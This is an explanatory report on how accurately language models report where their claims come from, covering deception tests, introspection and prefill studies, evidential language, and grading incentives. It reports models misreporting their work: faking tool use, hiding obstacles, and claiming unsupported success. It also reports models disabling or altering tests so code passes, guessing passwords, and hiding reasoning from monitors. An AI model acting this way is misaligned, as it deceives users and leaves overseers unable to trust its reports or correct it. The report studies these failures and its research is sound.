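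OpenAI tested the released model more systematically. In the broken-tools test mentioned earlier, researchers disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then asked questions that required it. In another test, they set programming tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish. OpenAI also used a second model to flag deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use, by reading the reasoning behind the replies. The table shows the share of replies classed as deceptive.

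| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Conversations representative of real use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The newer model was less deceptive with 10 of the 11 kinds of programming obstacle. OpenAI had trained it on impossible tasks of the same kinds, so these results are weaker evidence about situations that the training didn't cover. The results for representative conversations are broader, but they include every sort of deception, some of it minor. They also depend on the monitoring model. On OpenAI's test set, 81% of the replies the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive replies. The 81% could be lower in ordinary conversations, where deception is rarer and false alarms make up more of the flagged replies.

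gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, in which the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite. The "calculator hacking" described earlier, in which GPT-5.1 passed off a calculation in its browser as a search, may be a related problem, since OpenAI lists it under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A log that recorded only that the browser had run would seem to confirm the false account.

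Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. GPT-6 Astra did better in tests of deception than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that it also has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes similar findings about the next version, which was better at evading such monitors in some tests. A falling rate of flagged deception could therefore mean that replies are more honest or that the reasoning reveals less. Comparing the reply with the log of tool use avoids this problem.

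### Missing tools and unreported obstacles

A model can also claim to have used a tool it doesn't have. This is one kind of input hallucination, in which a model misstates its own context. Anthropic tests for it with two sets of 500 prompts. One set calls for a tool that the model doesn't have, and the other refers to missing content, such as a file. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the missing-tool cases and 93.8% of the missing-content cases.

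The model therefore invented something about two and a half times as often when a tool was missing as when an attachment was, possibly because the words "in the attached report" make a missing report easy to notice. A request that needs a missing tool may not look incomplete. If a user asks for today's exchange rate, the model can produce a plausible one from its weights, and the reply will look just like one based on a search. Anthropic's results aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because a broken tool returns an error that the model can read, while a missing tool returns nothing.

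Leaving out an obstacle can mislead a user as much as inventing a result. If a user asks for a summary of five reports and one won't open, a summary that doesn't mention this implies that it covers all five. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two of them more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

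Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, make these omissions much less frequent. This suggests that the models often had the information and didn't report it, since an instruction can't supply the name of a missing file. But the instructions might also make a model look more carefully at what went wrong, so some of the omissions could still have happened because the model hadn't kept track of the problem.

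*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied obstacles in more detail, using 102 bug-fixing tasks and twelve kinds of introduced fault, such as a folder that the agent couldn't write to. Eight models made 19,371 attempts of up to 80 steps each. Three of the faults let the agent edit the code but not test it. The tool for finishing a task had a field for whether the agent had verified the result, so an agent that repaired the code but couldn't open the test files should have entered "false". A field like this is the simplest kind of source report, and software can check it against the log.

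The agents had collected enough evidence to know that a fault needed outside help in 98.6% of attempts at such faults. In 33.5%, they still continued until they ran out of steps. Some tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, and some claimed successes that the log didn't support. Giving the agents a way to ask a person for help reduced the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%.

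Another model judged the requests for help and found that almost all of them named the fault and the help required, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and what it had verified. This might be because the fault often appears in a one-line error message, whereas the agent's progress is spread over many steps. The gap is serious for whoever takes over, because an untested repair looks the same as one that passed.

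### Real checks that share the error

Even a true report that a model ran its code and checked the result can mislead. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or breaks by dividing it into small pieces. They compared the resulting programs with reference solutions that the models couldn't see.

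Six of the models worked as agents, which could run and revise their code before submitting it. One of the two agent systems accepted a submission only if the model had run some code and its latest run had ended without an error, so a claim to have run code was always true in that system. Across both systems, 249 of the 926 submissions (27%) were wrong.

The researchers had three AI models classify what had gone wrong with the checks behind each of the 249 failures. The three gave identical labels in 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. One submission could have several faults.

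| Fault in the checking | Failures affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| The tests covered only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as whether a matrix was symmetric |
| The code and the check shared an error or an unproven assumption | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a property of the material in both |
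| The model changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The model changed the code after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna's last edit produced negative values for a quantity that can't be negative |
| The tests were too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result |

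Kimi K3 misread the material's property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. The code passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. The model's tests could show only that the code matched its reading of the task. "I checked it" was true, but a user would have taken it to mean that the result had support beyond the model's first assumption.

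How much a shared error matters depends on how often it occurs. Let w be the share of a model's programs that are wrong and d the share of wrong programs that its tests catch. If the tests always accept correct programs, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)]

Suppose 20% of the programs are wrong and the tests catch 90% of those. Then 2.4% of the accepted programs are wrong. Now suppose that half of the wrong programs come from misreadings that the model repeats in its tests, so the tests can't catch them. The tests then catch 45% of the wrong programs, and 12.1% of the accepted programs are wrong. In both cases, the model can report that every test passed.

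The 28.5% in the table is a share of failures. The 71 cases make up about 8% of all 926 submissions. Correct submissions may also have had checks that depended on the model's own assumptions, where the assumptions were right or did no harm, but the researchers didn't examine those checks.

Other faults in the table concern keeping track of versions. If a model edits its code after the last test, "I tested this code" is true of an earlier version but not of the one the user receives. Fourteen of the 15 such cases came from the system that required a successful run, because the software checked that the latest run had succeeded but not that it had used the submitted code. An accurate report would have to say which version was tested. When a model changes a test to match its output, the final log shows only passing tests, and a reader would need the earlier versions to notice the change.

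A model can be good at writing programs but worse at checking them. Hamdi and colleagues also had 15 models write tests without running anything. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 82.4% and 82.6%.

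One remedy is to have a second model check the work. The researchers tried this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, one as the coder and the other as the tester. The tester received the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It could not see the coder's conversation, and only the tester could approve a submission.

In one run, Fable's first program reproduced a known solution with an error of about 0.00000000001. Fable could truthfully have reported that the program matched the theory. Astra then tested the program on other shapes and loads, and it failed 7 of 15 tests. A first correction reduced the failures to 4. Astra also moved the whole boundary the same distance, which should have moved every point with it. An interior point ended up in the wrong place, and this led Fable to a mistake in one of its formulas. The third version passed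 all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the independent benchmark.

With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. Working alone and without running code, Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. The researchers didn't test either model alone with the ability to run code, so that ability may account for some of the improvement. They recommend comparing one agent with two on the same computing budget.

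The two pairs submitted 170 programs, and a tester had approved every one, but 16 were wrong. The coder and the tester worked from the same task description, and models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If the coder and tester misread a term the same way, the tester's approval adds no evidence that the program is right.

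## Can a model tell what it was told from what it said itself?

A chatbot's context soon contains both the user's statements and the model's own. Suppose a model helping a user plan a trip guesses that a hotel near the station costs about $140. Twenty messages later it writes, "Since you said the hotel is $140, you have $60 left for dinner." The user never gave that price and may now assume someone checked it.

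Chat software marks each message as the user's or the model's, so the context contains the information the model needs to tell them apart. People don't have such marks, and psychologists have studied the errors they make.

### How people work out where a memory came from

Source monitoring means working out where a remembered item came from. Researchers still use the framework that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Its central idea, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues explain in *Monitoring what is real* (2017), is that memories are not labelled with their source. People infer it from features of the memory, such as sounds, places, feelings and traces of their own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude it was on the radio, not television.

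Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for judging whether a remembered event was perceived or imagined. On average, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail, and memories of imagined events contain more of the thinking that produced them. These are only averages, so people can mistake a vivid daydream for a real event.

People also guess a claim's source from what seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, perhaps without remembering the newspaper at all. Such guesses work well for typical claims and fail for unusual ones, so the errors are systematic. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* mentions a more familiar error, telling a joke to the person you heard it from.

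People often make errors even in simple tasks. In *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, 1,375 people heard some words and imagined others, and were 65% accurate overall in a later memory test. They mistook heard words for imagined ones more often than the reverse.

A model's weights keep little record of sources, so a model may have to use features such as style and plausibility to infer the source of something it learned in training. For text in the context, it could check who wrote the message.

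### Six models and a list of word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a reality-monitoring task for language models. The model either receives two words and must repeat the second, or receives one word and a blank and must make up the second. It rates how closely related the words are, then states whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and gives its confidence from 1 to 6.

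The researchers tested six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion weights. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

In the first experiment, each model judged every word right after writing it. The whole task took one reply in one version and four separate replies in the other. Every model correctly identified its own words 100% of the time in both versions.

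That score alone doesn't show that a model can tell the two kinds of words apart, because a model that called every word its own would also get 100%. The supplied words are the harder test. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of them right in one reply and 100% in separate replies, while the smallest Gemma model got only 47.9% right in separate replies.

Some errors began before a model was asked about the source, when it wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. The smallest Gemma did this with 63.2% of supplied words in the one-reply version. If it then called the new word its own, the researchers counted an error, even though it had made up the word. Separate replies reduced its copying errors to 10.4%, but its accuracy about the source of correctly copied words fell from 100% to 53.5%, so copying errors don't explain all of its mistakes.

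In the second experiment, the model completed 10 or 20 pairs before it was asked about sources. It then received only the first word of each pair and had to state whether it had been given the second word or had produced it itself. In half of the conversations, the model also learned from each new message whether its previous answer was right. The table shows average accuracy over 4,800 conversations. Guessing would give 50%.

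| | Own words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| All conversations | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most words to the user, including most of their own. Ranjan and colleagues note that people make a similar mistake with word pairs, often remembering a word they imagined as one they were given. Feedback raised accuracy on the models' own words by 18 percentage points but lowered it on the user's words by 20, so the average hardly changed. Feedback seems to have changed which answer the models tended to give more than how well they distinguished their own words from the user's.

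To separate the two, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of a model's own words that it labels as its own, and F is the share of supplied words that it labels as its own. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1. A model that gives the same answer every time has a d′ of zero, although it gets half the words right.

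Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero. Llama 3.3 did much better, scoring 2.0 on the short list and 1.6 on the long one. With feedback on the short list, Llama's d′ rose to 2.3, but the smallest Gemma's fell to −0.95. Guessing would give a d′ of about zero, so this Gemma apparently distinguished the words to some extent but gave them the wrong labels.

In the first experiment, the models were more confident when they were right. In the second, their confidence was almost useless for judging whether they were right. Average confidence on the six-point scale differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong answers, because two small, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers.

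Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback on the short list, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.34 for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to different levels of confidence for the two kinds of word, since feedback made its confidence more informative among supplied words alone.

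The paper gives two possible reasons why feedback didn't improve confidence, though its experiment tested neither. First, the feedback told the models only whether an answer was right, not why. Second, other research suggests that models favor answers they have already given but overreact when contradicted.

The low accuracy is surprising because the models didn't have to remember anything as people do. The earlier messages were still in the conversation, and a person with the transcript could have found each pair and checked for a blank. But the required answer format left the models no room to write out such a search. The researchers also left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the software might have dropped early messages from some conversations. Missing messages are less likely to explain the whole result, though, because Llama 3.3 did well in the same setup and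 doubling the list lowered accuracy only slightly.

All six are small or mid-sized open models, much less capable than the leading commercial ones. Llama 4 was the largest but did about as well as the smaller models on several measures, so size alone didn't determine the results. The experiments show that a model can pass an immediate test and fail a delayed one, but they don't measure how often current chatbots confuse their own statements with a user's.

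### Replies that someone else wrote

The marks that show who wrote each part of a conversation can be wrong. Some companies let software developers write the beginning of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, which is called prefilling. The software still marks this text as the model's, so a model can't recognize a prefill from the marks alone.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other option (a prefill). Afterward they asked the model whether any of its earlier text was a prefill. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on the insertion method, and never labeled its own text a prefill. With the most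 helpful prompt, it recognized 95% of prefills in its reasoning.

The researchers then used more realistic transcripts, where models relied on several misleading cues:

- GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the task had succeeded.
- Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones.
- A software fault had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that it hadn't written them, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially.

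Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognizing its own work in programming transcripts but close to chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Johnson and colleagues developed their framework for people, but it also describes this kind of judgment well. The models inferred a source from features that often go with it, and were wrong when those features were misleading. People make much the same error when they take credit for a success and forget that they suggested something that failed.

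Models also seldom mention a prefill unless someone asks. In a test of 14 models on the same set of conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was best at distinguishing original replies from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked them to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned that a reply wasn't theirs, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model may therefore have information about a reply's source without mentioning it.

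### Getting Claude to accept an inserted word

A model could decide that it didn't write something by rereading the conversation and judging that the words are unlikely, as anyone with the transcript could. Or it could draw on a trace of what it had been about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey tried to distinguish these possibilities in several Claude models.

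Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted reply. He got this pattern by recording the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for the same request about other words. The transcript stayed the same, but the model now accepted "bread" more often as the word it had intended. It even made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

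Lindsey used 50 combinations of sentence and word. Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, so the added pattern had to match the inserted word. Adding the "bread" pattern only after the reply, while the model read the question about it, didn't have that effect either. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, and strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

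Since the text was identical with and without the pattern, the change in the model's answer must have come from its internal state. It's less clear that this state was an intention. The pattern may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so the model could also have arrived at "bread" by working out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, which makes it less likely that the pattern had overwritten the text. He accepts that the model could be using anything between the original text and a stored intention.

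In a follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and told it to answer, then report whether the beginning of its answer was a prefill, meaning text it had not written. For the food prompt, they began its reply with "Haggis is". In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that the beginning was a prefill.

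The researchers then replaced the cached state of the user's prompt with the state from a prompt asking for a description of haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. They also tried eight topics that the model had chosen itself. In all eight, replacing the cached prompt with one about another topic could make the model report a prefill that didn't exist.

The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model apparently compares the prompt with the answer only when it has to report. But Afendulev and colleagues found that reports about documents didn't change when they replaced the cached document after the answer. So one kind of source report can depend on rereading the context, while another depends on a state left over from producing the answer.

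G. and Lindsey interpret their result as a comparison with a stored intention. But the replaced state also contained a different question. Anyone who believed the user had asked about haggis would find "Haggis is" a natural way to begin a reply, and would suspect something was wrong if the reply was about pizza. The experiment shows where the model gets the information for its report, but not that this information goes beyond the transcript.

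The same study found that a model's behavior can reflect who wrote a text even when nobody asks the model about it. Post-trained models predicted the next token with more certainty when the preceding text was their own than when it was another model's. The difference was absent in models of about 2 billion weights and largest in those of about 70 billion. When the researchers changed only the part of the internal state related to this certainty, the model's report about prefills stayed the same, so the report apparently doesn't depend on that part.

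### The dispute over privileged access

A model has privileged access to its own state if it can report something about that state that nobody could infer from the text alone. Binder and colleagues argued in 2024 that models have some privileged access. They trained two models to predict how one of them would behave, for instance whether it would answer a prompt with an odd or an even number. That model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, although both had learned from the same examples. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

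Song and colleagues disagreed. According to Lindsey's summary of their work, models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no further advantage in self-prediction. In 2025, they also proposed a stricter standard for introspection, under which a model's self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

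Lindsey thinks a model does predict itself better, because it has access to the concepts it has learned. But he thinks this doesn't require the model to examine its own processing, since it might just work out what it would answer. These experiments concern what a model will do rather than where an answer came from, so neither side's results show whether a model is accurate when it reports an answer's source.

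In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examined a test that comes much closer to source reports. In that test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models statements that contradicted facts they knew, for example that the capital of France is Rome. From the models' activations, they measured how strongly each model favored its own fact and how strongly it favored the false claim, and sorted the results into three levels. The models then had to predict the levels from examples. Success seemed to show that a model can detect whether its own knowledge or its context has more influence.

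Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task. It received only representations of the two names, "France" and "Rome", from before the model had processed them in context, so nothing indicated that the prompt contained a false claim. The table shows how often the models and the classifier predicted the correct level.

| | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Own fact: the model | 46% | 48% |
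| Own fact: the classifier | 50% | 57% |
| False claim: the model | 54% | 42% |
| False claim: the classifier | 55% | 50% |

The models may have done no more than the classifier did. The researchers suspect that the names contain clues, such as how common they are, since models usually know more about common things and are harder to talk out of what they know. The models had only 30 examples to learn from, while the classifier could draw on a larger set, so the results don't show that the models used these clues, only that the original test couldn't rule it out.

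Singh and colleagues also examined Lindsey's best-known experiment, in which he added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Singh and colleagues couldn't alter Claude's activations, so they used open models. They also added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, with a line such as "You are obsessed with X."

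Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too, although nobody had changed their activations. When the researchers added "text manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection. The researchers concluded that the models may only detect that something is unusual. Similarly, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and often named a common, concrete one instead.

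This explanation fits the inserted-word experiment less well. If Claude had only noticed that its state was unusual, the pattern for any word should have had the same effect as the pattern for "bread". Singh and colleagues didn't test that experiment, and nobody has yet checked whether prompts that suggest "bread" in words alone make the model accept the inserted word as readily.

### Which source reports need privileged access

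Singh and colleagues say that introspection requires more than privileged access. The model must also represent facts about its own internal states, such as that it guessed an answer, rather than just react to those states. They point out that source monitoring is separate, because a model could correctly report the source of a signal in a simpler way. A user who asks where the $140 came from needs the right answer, whether or not the model introspected to get it.

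A model can make many source reports from the transcript alone, which shows whether the user gave the price, whether a search ran and whether a document contains a certain sentence. Privileged access is irrelevant to these reports, and a model that gets one wrong has failed to use text it already had. The word-pair experiments are directly relevant to such reports, but the injected-thought experiments are barely relevant because nobody adds patterns to a chatbot's activations in ordinary use.

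The transcript isn't enough to tell where an answer came from when a document and the model's weights both support it, or when the model might have either remembered the product of two numbers or calculated it. In these cases, a model would need information about its own processing to do better than an outside reader. The reports that Afendulev and colleagues studied don't settle whether models have this information, because an outsider could have given the same reports by checking whether the document supported the answer.

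A test of privileged access would need transcripts that look the same even though the answers came from different sources. Experimenters could train two copies of a model on different facts, so that only one knows the answer to a question, then give both copies the question and a document containing the answer. If the copies correctly reported different sources, they would have done better than anyone could by reading the transcripts. But the copy that already knew the answer might still have used the document, so the experimenters would also have to change the document and check whether that copy's answer changed.

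## What do models tell users about their sources, and can training make it more accurate?

English speakers can leave out where a claim came from. Someone who says "The water was off this morning" may have turned on the tap or read a text alert from the city. The speaker can make the difference clear by adding "I saw" or "according to the city", phrases that linguists call evidentials. A model learns these phrases from its training text like any other words, so it can write them without having tracked a source.

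### When grammar asks for a source

Some languages mark the source of a statement in their grammar. Turkish has two past-tense endings, traditionally called direct and indirect. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" suggests that the speaker heard about it or inferred it.

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, had 75 native speakers complete sentences that reported secondhand information. The source was either trustworthy, such as a city's text alert about the water supply, or unreliable, such as a neighbor. Among answers that used the direct or indirect ending, 67.7% used the direct one when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was unreliable. If the endings marked only the source, all of these answers would have used the indirect one. So Turkish speakers, too,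 mix source with confidence, using the ending partly to show how firmly they stand behind a claim.

The researchers gave 200 such sentences to ten models, most of them small and adapted to Turkish. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, weakly followed the human pattern. It used the direct ending in 98.5% of usable answers for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for unreliable ones. Orbita did the opposite, using the direct ending less often for trustworthy sources (67.5%) than for unreliable ones (81.5%). Several models rarely produced a usable answer. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which may do much better. But any model that writes Turkish must choose an ending for its past-tense verbs, whether or not it has tracked where the claim came from.

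### Source phrases in English

Models treat hearsay differently when they read it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable a statement was before and after they received one new piece of information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

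In 13 of 15 setups, the models changed their estimates 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when the wording was "Someone said that". This discount may not be entirely sensible, because in many setups the hearsay wording also made models move their estimates in the wrong direction more often. Jhang doesn't claim the discount was the right size, since nobody knows how far the estimates should have moved.

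Older models responded to source phrases even when the phrases were false. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) added 50 phrases to trivia questions, such as "Wikipedia says it's" when nobody had consulted Wikipedia, and had models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 families complete the answer. GPT-4 was right 82.0% of the time with phrases that indicated a source and 79.9% of the time with the others.

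Phrases expressing certainty made the models less accurate. On one set of questions, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The researchers found a likely reason: "I'm sure" and "It must be" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The models may therefore have learned which phrases tend to accompany correct answers, without treating them as statements about evidence. The researchers warned that a model trained to write "Wikipedia says" could give users believable but false attributions. Developers have since replaced these models, but the warning applies to any model that writes such phrases without having a source.

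Newer models write many careful-sounding phrases. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 essays people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The table gives the average number of phrases per sentence. "Performed hesitancy" is Bakhshi's term for language that sounds uncertain without tying the claim to any evidence.

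| | Models | Human experts | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases that indicate evidence or likelihood | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.182 |
| Performed hesitancy | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

The models also ended 24.0% of their essays by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for experts. The prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so they may write differently without it. A language model labeled the phrases, and Bakhshi didn't compare its labels with people's. The study also didn't check whether the phrases it counted were true, for example whether a model that wrote "some studies suggest" had learned the claim from studies.

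How often a model comments on its own knowledge may depend mostly on who trained it. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of knowledge that models have but fail to produce, counted self-reports from six models and found between 10 and 1,142 per model. Models from the same family had a similar style regardless of size, perhaps because post-training set that style.

### Where "As an AI language model" comes from

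In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced a well-known disclaimer to its origin by counting phrases in published training text. The table shows how often three phrases occur per billion tokens. The Pile is a collection of pretraining text from before chatbot conversations were common online, and Dolma is a later collection. The last two columns cover post-training text for OLMo 2, an open model that preceded Olmo 3.

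| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Pairs of better and worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

People often write that they don't have time, and assistants in training examples often write that they don't have access to something. Šekrst had a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have". After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model gave "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. After further training on about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen example conversations, the model was much more likely to deny having feelings, and both words had a probability of about 24%.

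The disclaimer also depended on the format of the conversation. The finished assistant referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of its replies to a set of test prompts when the conversation included the usual marks showing whose turn it was, and in 5.2% when it didn't.

Drawing on theories of testimony, Šekrst argues that a report is evidence for a state only if that state helped to produce the report. One test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. Šekrst applies this condition to consciousness, where nobody knows how to vary the state, and concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to have it.

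A developer can test a model's reports about its sources by changing which sources it has, for example by switching a search tool on and off. If the model writes "I don't have access to real-time information" in both cases, it is repeating a learned phrase that is true only when the tool is off.

Other disclaimers are always true but give the user no information about the claim that follows. A model could write the first half of "As an AI, I can't smell, but durian smells of onions" about any fruit. It doesn't indicate whether many people described the smell or the model inferred it from a list of chemicals. The disclaimer may even make a reader think that the model has considered its sources.

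### Claims to human experiences

The same OLMo 2 assistant also described experiences it could not have had. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs through a park, in 24 of 25 attempts. It could write as a machine when told to, since 12 of 25 entries by "a fictional AI" had content that suited one. When asked directly, it denied being conscious 23 times out of 25, often with the standard disclaimer.

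Asking for a diary invites a model to write in a familiar form, so the entries are weaker evidence of a false belief than a jog mentioned in answer to a plain question. They do suggest how claims to human experiences arise. In pretraining text, "I" nearly always refers to a person. Šekrst collected 42,500 continuations from Pythia, an older model with 410 million weights and no post-training, and found only 62 in which "I" was an AI, all apparently by accident. The model mostly continued as a human speaker, such as someone answering a reporter.

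Post-training teaches the model to write as an assistant, but it can still write as a person would when a prompt resembles a diary or a travel forum. For example, a model that completes a durian review well will write a sentence like "When I smelled one, it reminded me of onions," because such sentences are likely in a review.

Šekrst's models are tiny, and a current chatbot may respond to the diary prompt quite differently. But o3, a larger model, has shown a related problem. OpenAI reports that it sometimes fabricated prior experiences and claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't, but doesn't say how often.

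### Why training can reward a false source report

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. According to Jhang's summary, Kalai and colleagues showed in 2025 that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty.

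OpenAI published results that illustrate the problem, from a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, which the models answered without web search.

| | Right | Wrong | Score if only right answers count | Score if a wrong answer also costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |

The newer model declined about half the questions and gave far fewer wrong answers, but a ranking by accuracy alone would put it second. Under a penalty of *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when

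*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of one point, the model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% likely.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't make source reports accurate, because a model can answer correctly and still misreport its source. Suppose a model can't open a web page the user asked about. If it admits this and answers from memory, a grader gives it 0.6 points. If it writes "according to the page" and gives the same answer, it gets 0.9 points, or none if the grader notices the false claim. If the grader notices with probability *q*, the false report scores 0.9(1 − *q*) on average, more than the admission whenever *q* is below one third.

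A grader comparing two replies often has little chance of telling which model opened the source page. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a supervisor normally receives only the finished text, not the computation that produced it.

A developer can solve part of this problem by giving the grader the tool log. The grader can then reject "I ran the code" if no code ran. Software can also check whether a quotation appears in its claimed source, and such checks find errors. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) gave four models a company's entire public record and told them to support each answer with exact quotations. Depending on the model, 1% to 30% of cited answers included a quotation that wasn't word for word.

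Even an exact quotation doesn't show that the model got its answer from the quoted passage. When every quotation was exact, only 49% to 73% of the scorable answers were correct. A model can reach an answer first and then find a passage that looks related, and checking a log or searching for the quoted words won't detect this.

### Training models to admit what is missing

Developers say they want more than correct answers. Under OpenAI's definition, a false claim about a source would count as deception even if the answer were right. Šekrst reports that Anthropic, in its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, asks the model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious instead of asserting or denying it. That rule concerns the model's nature, so a model could follow it perfectly and still invent the source of a fact.

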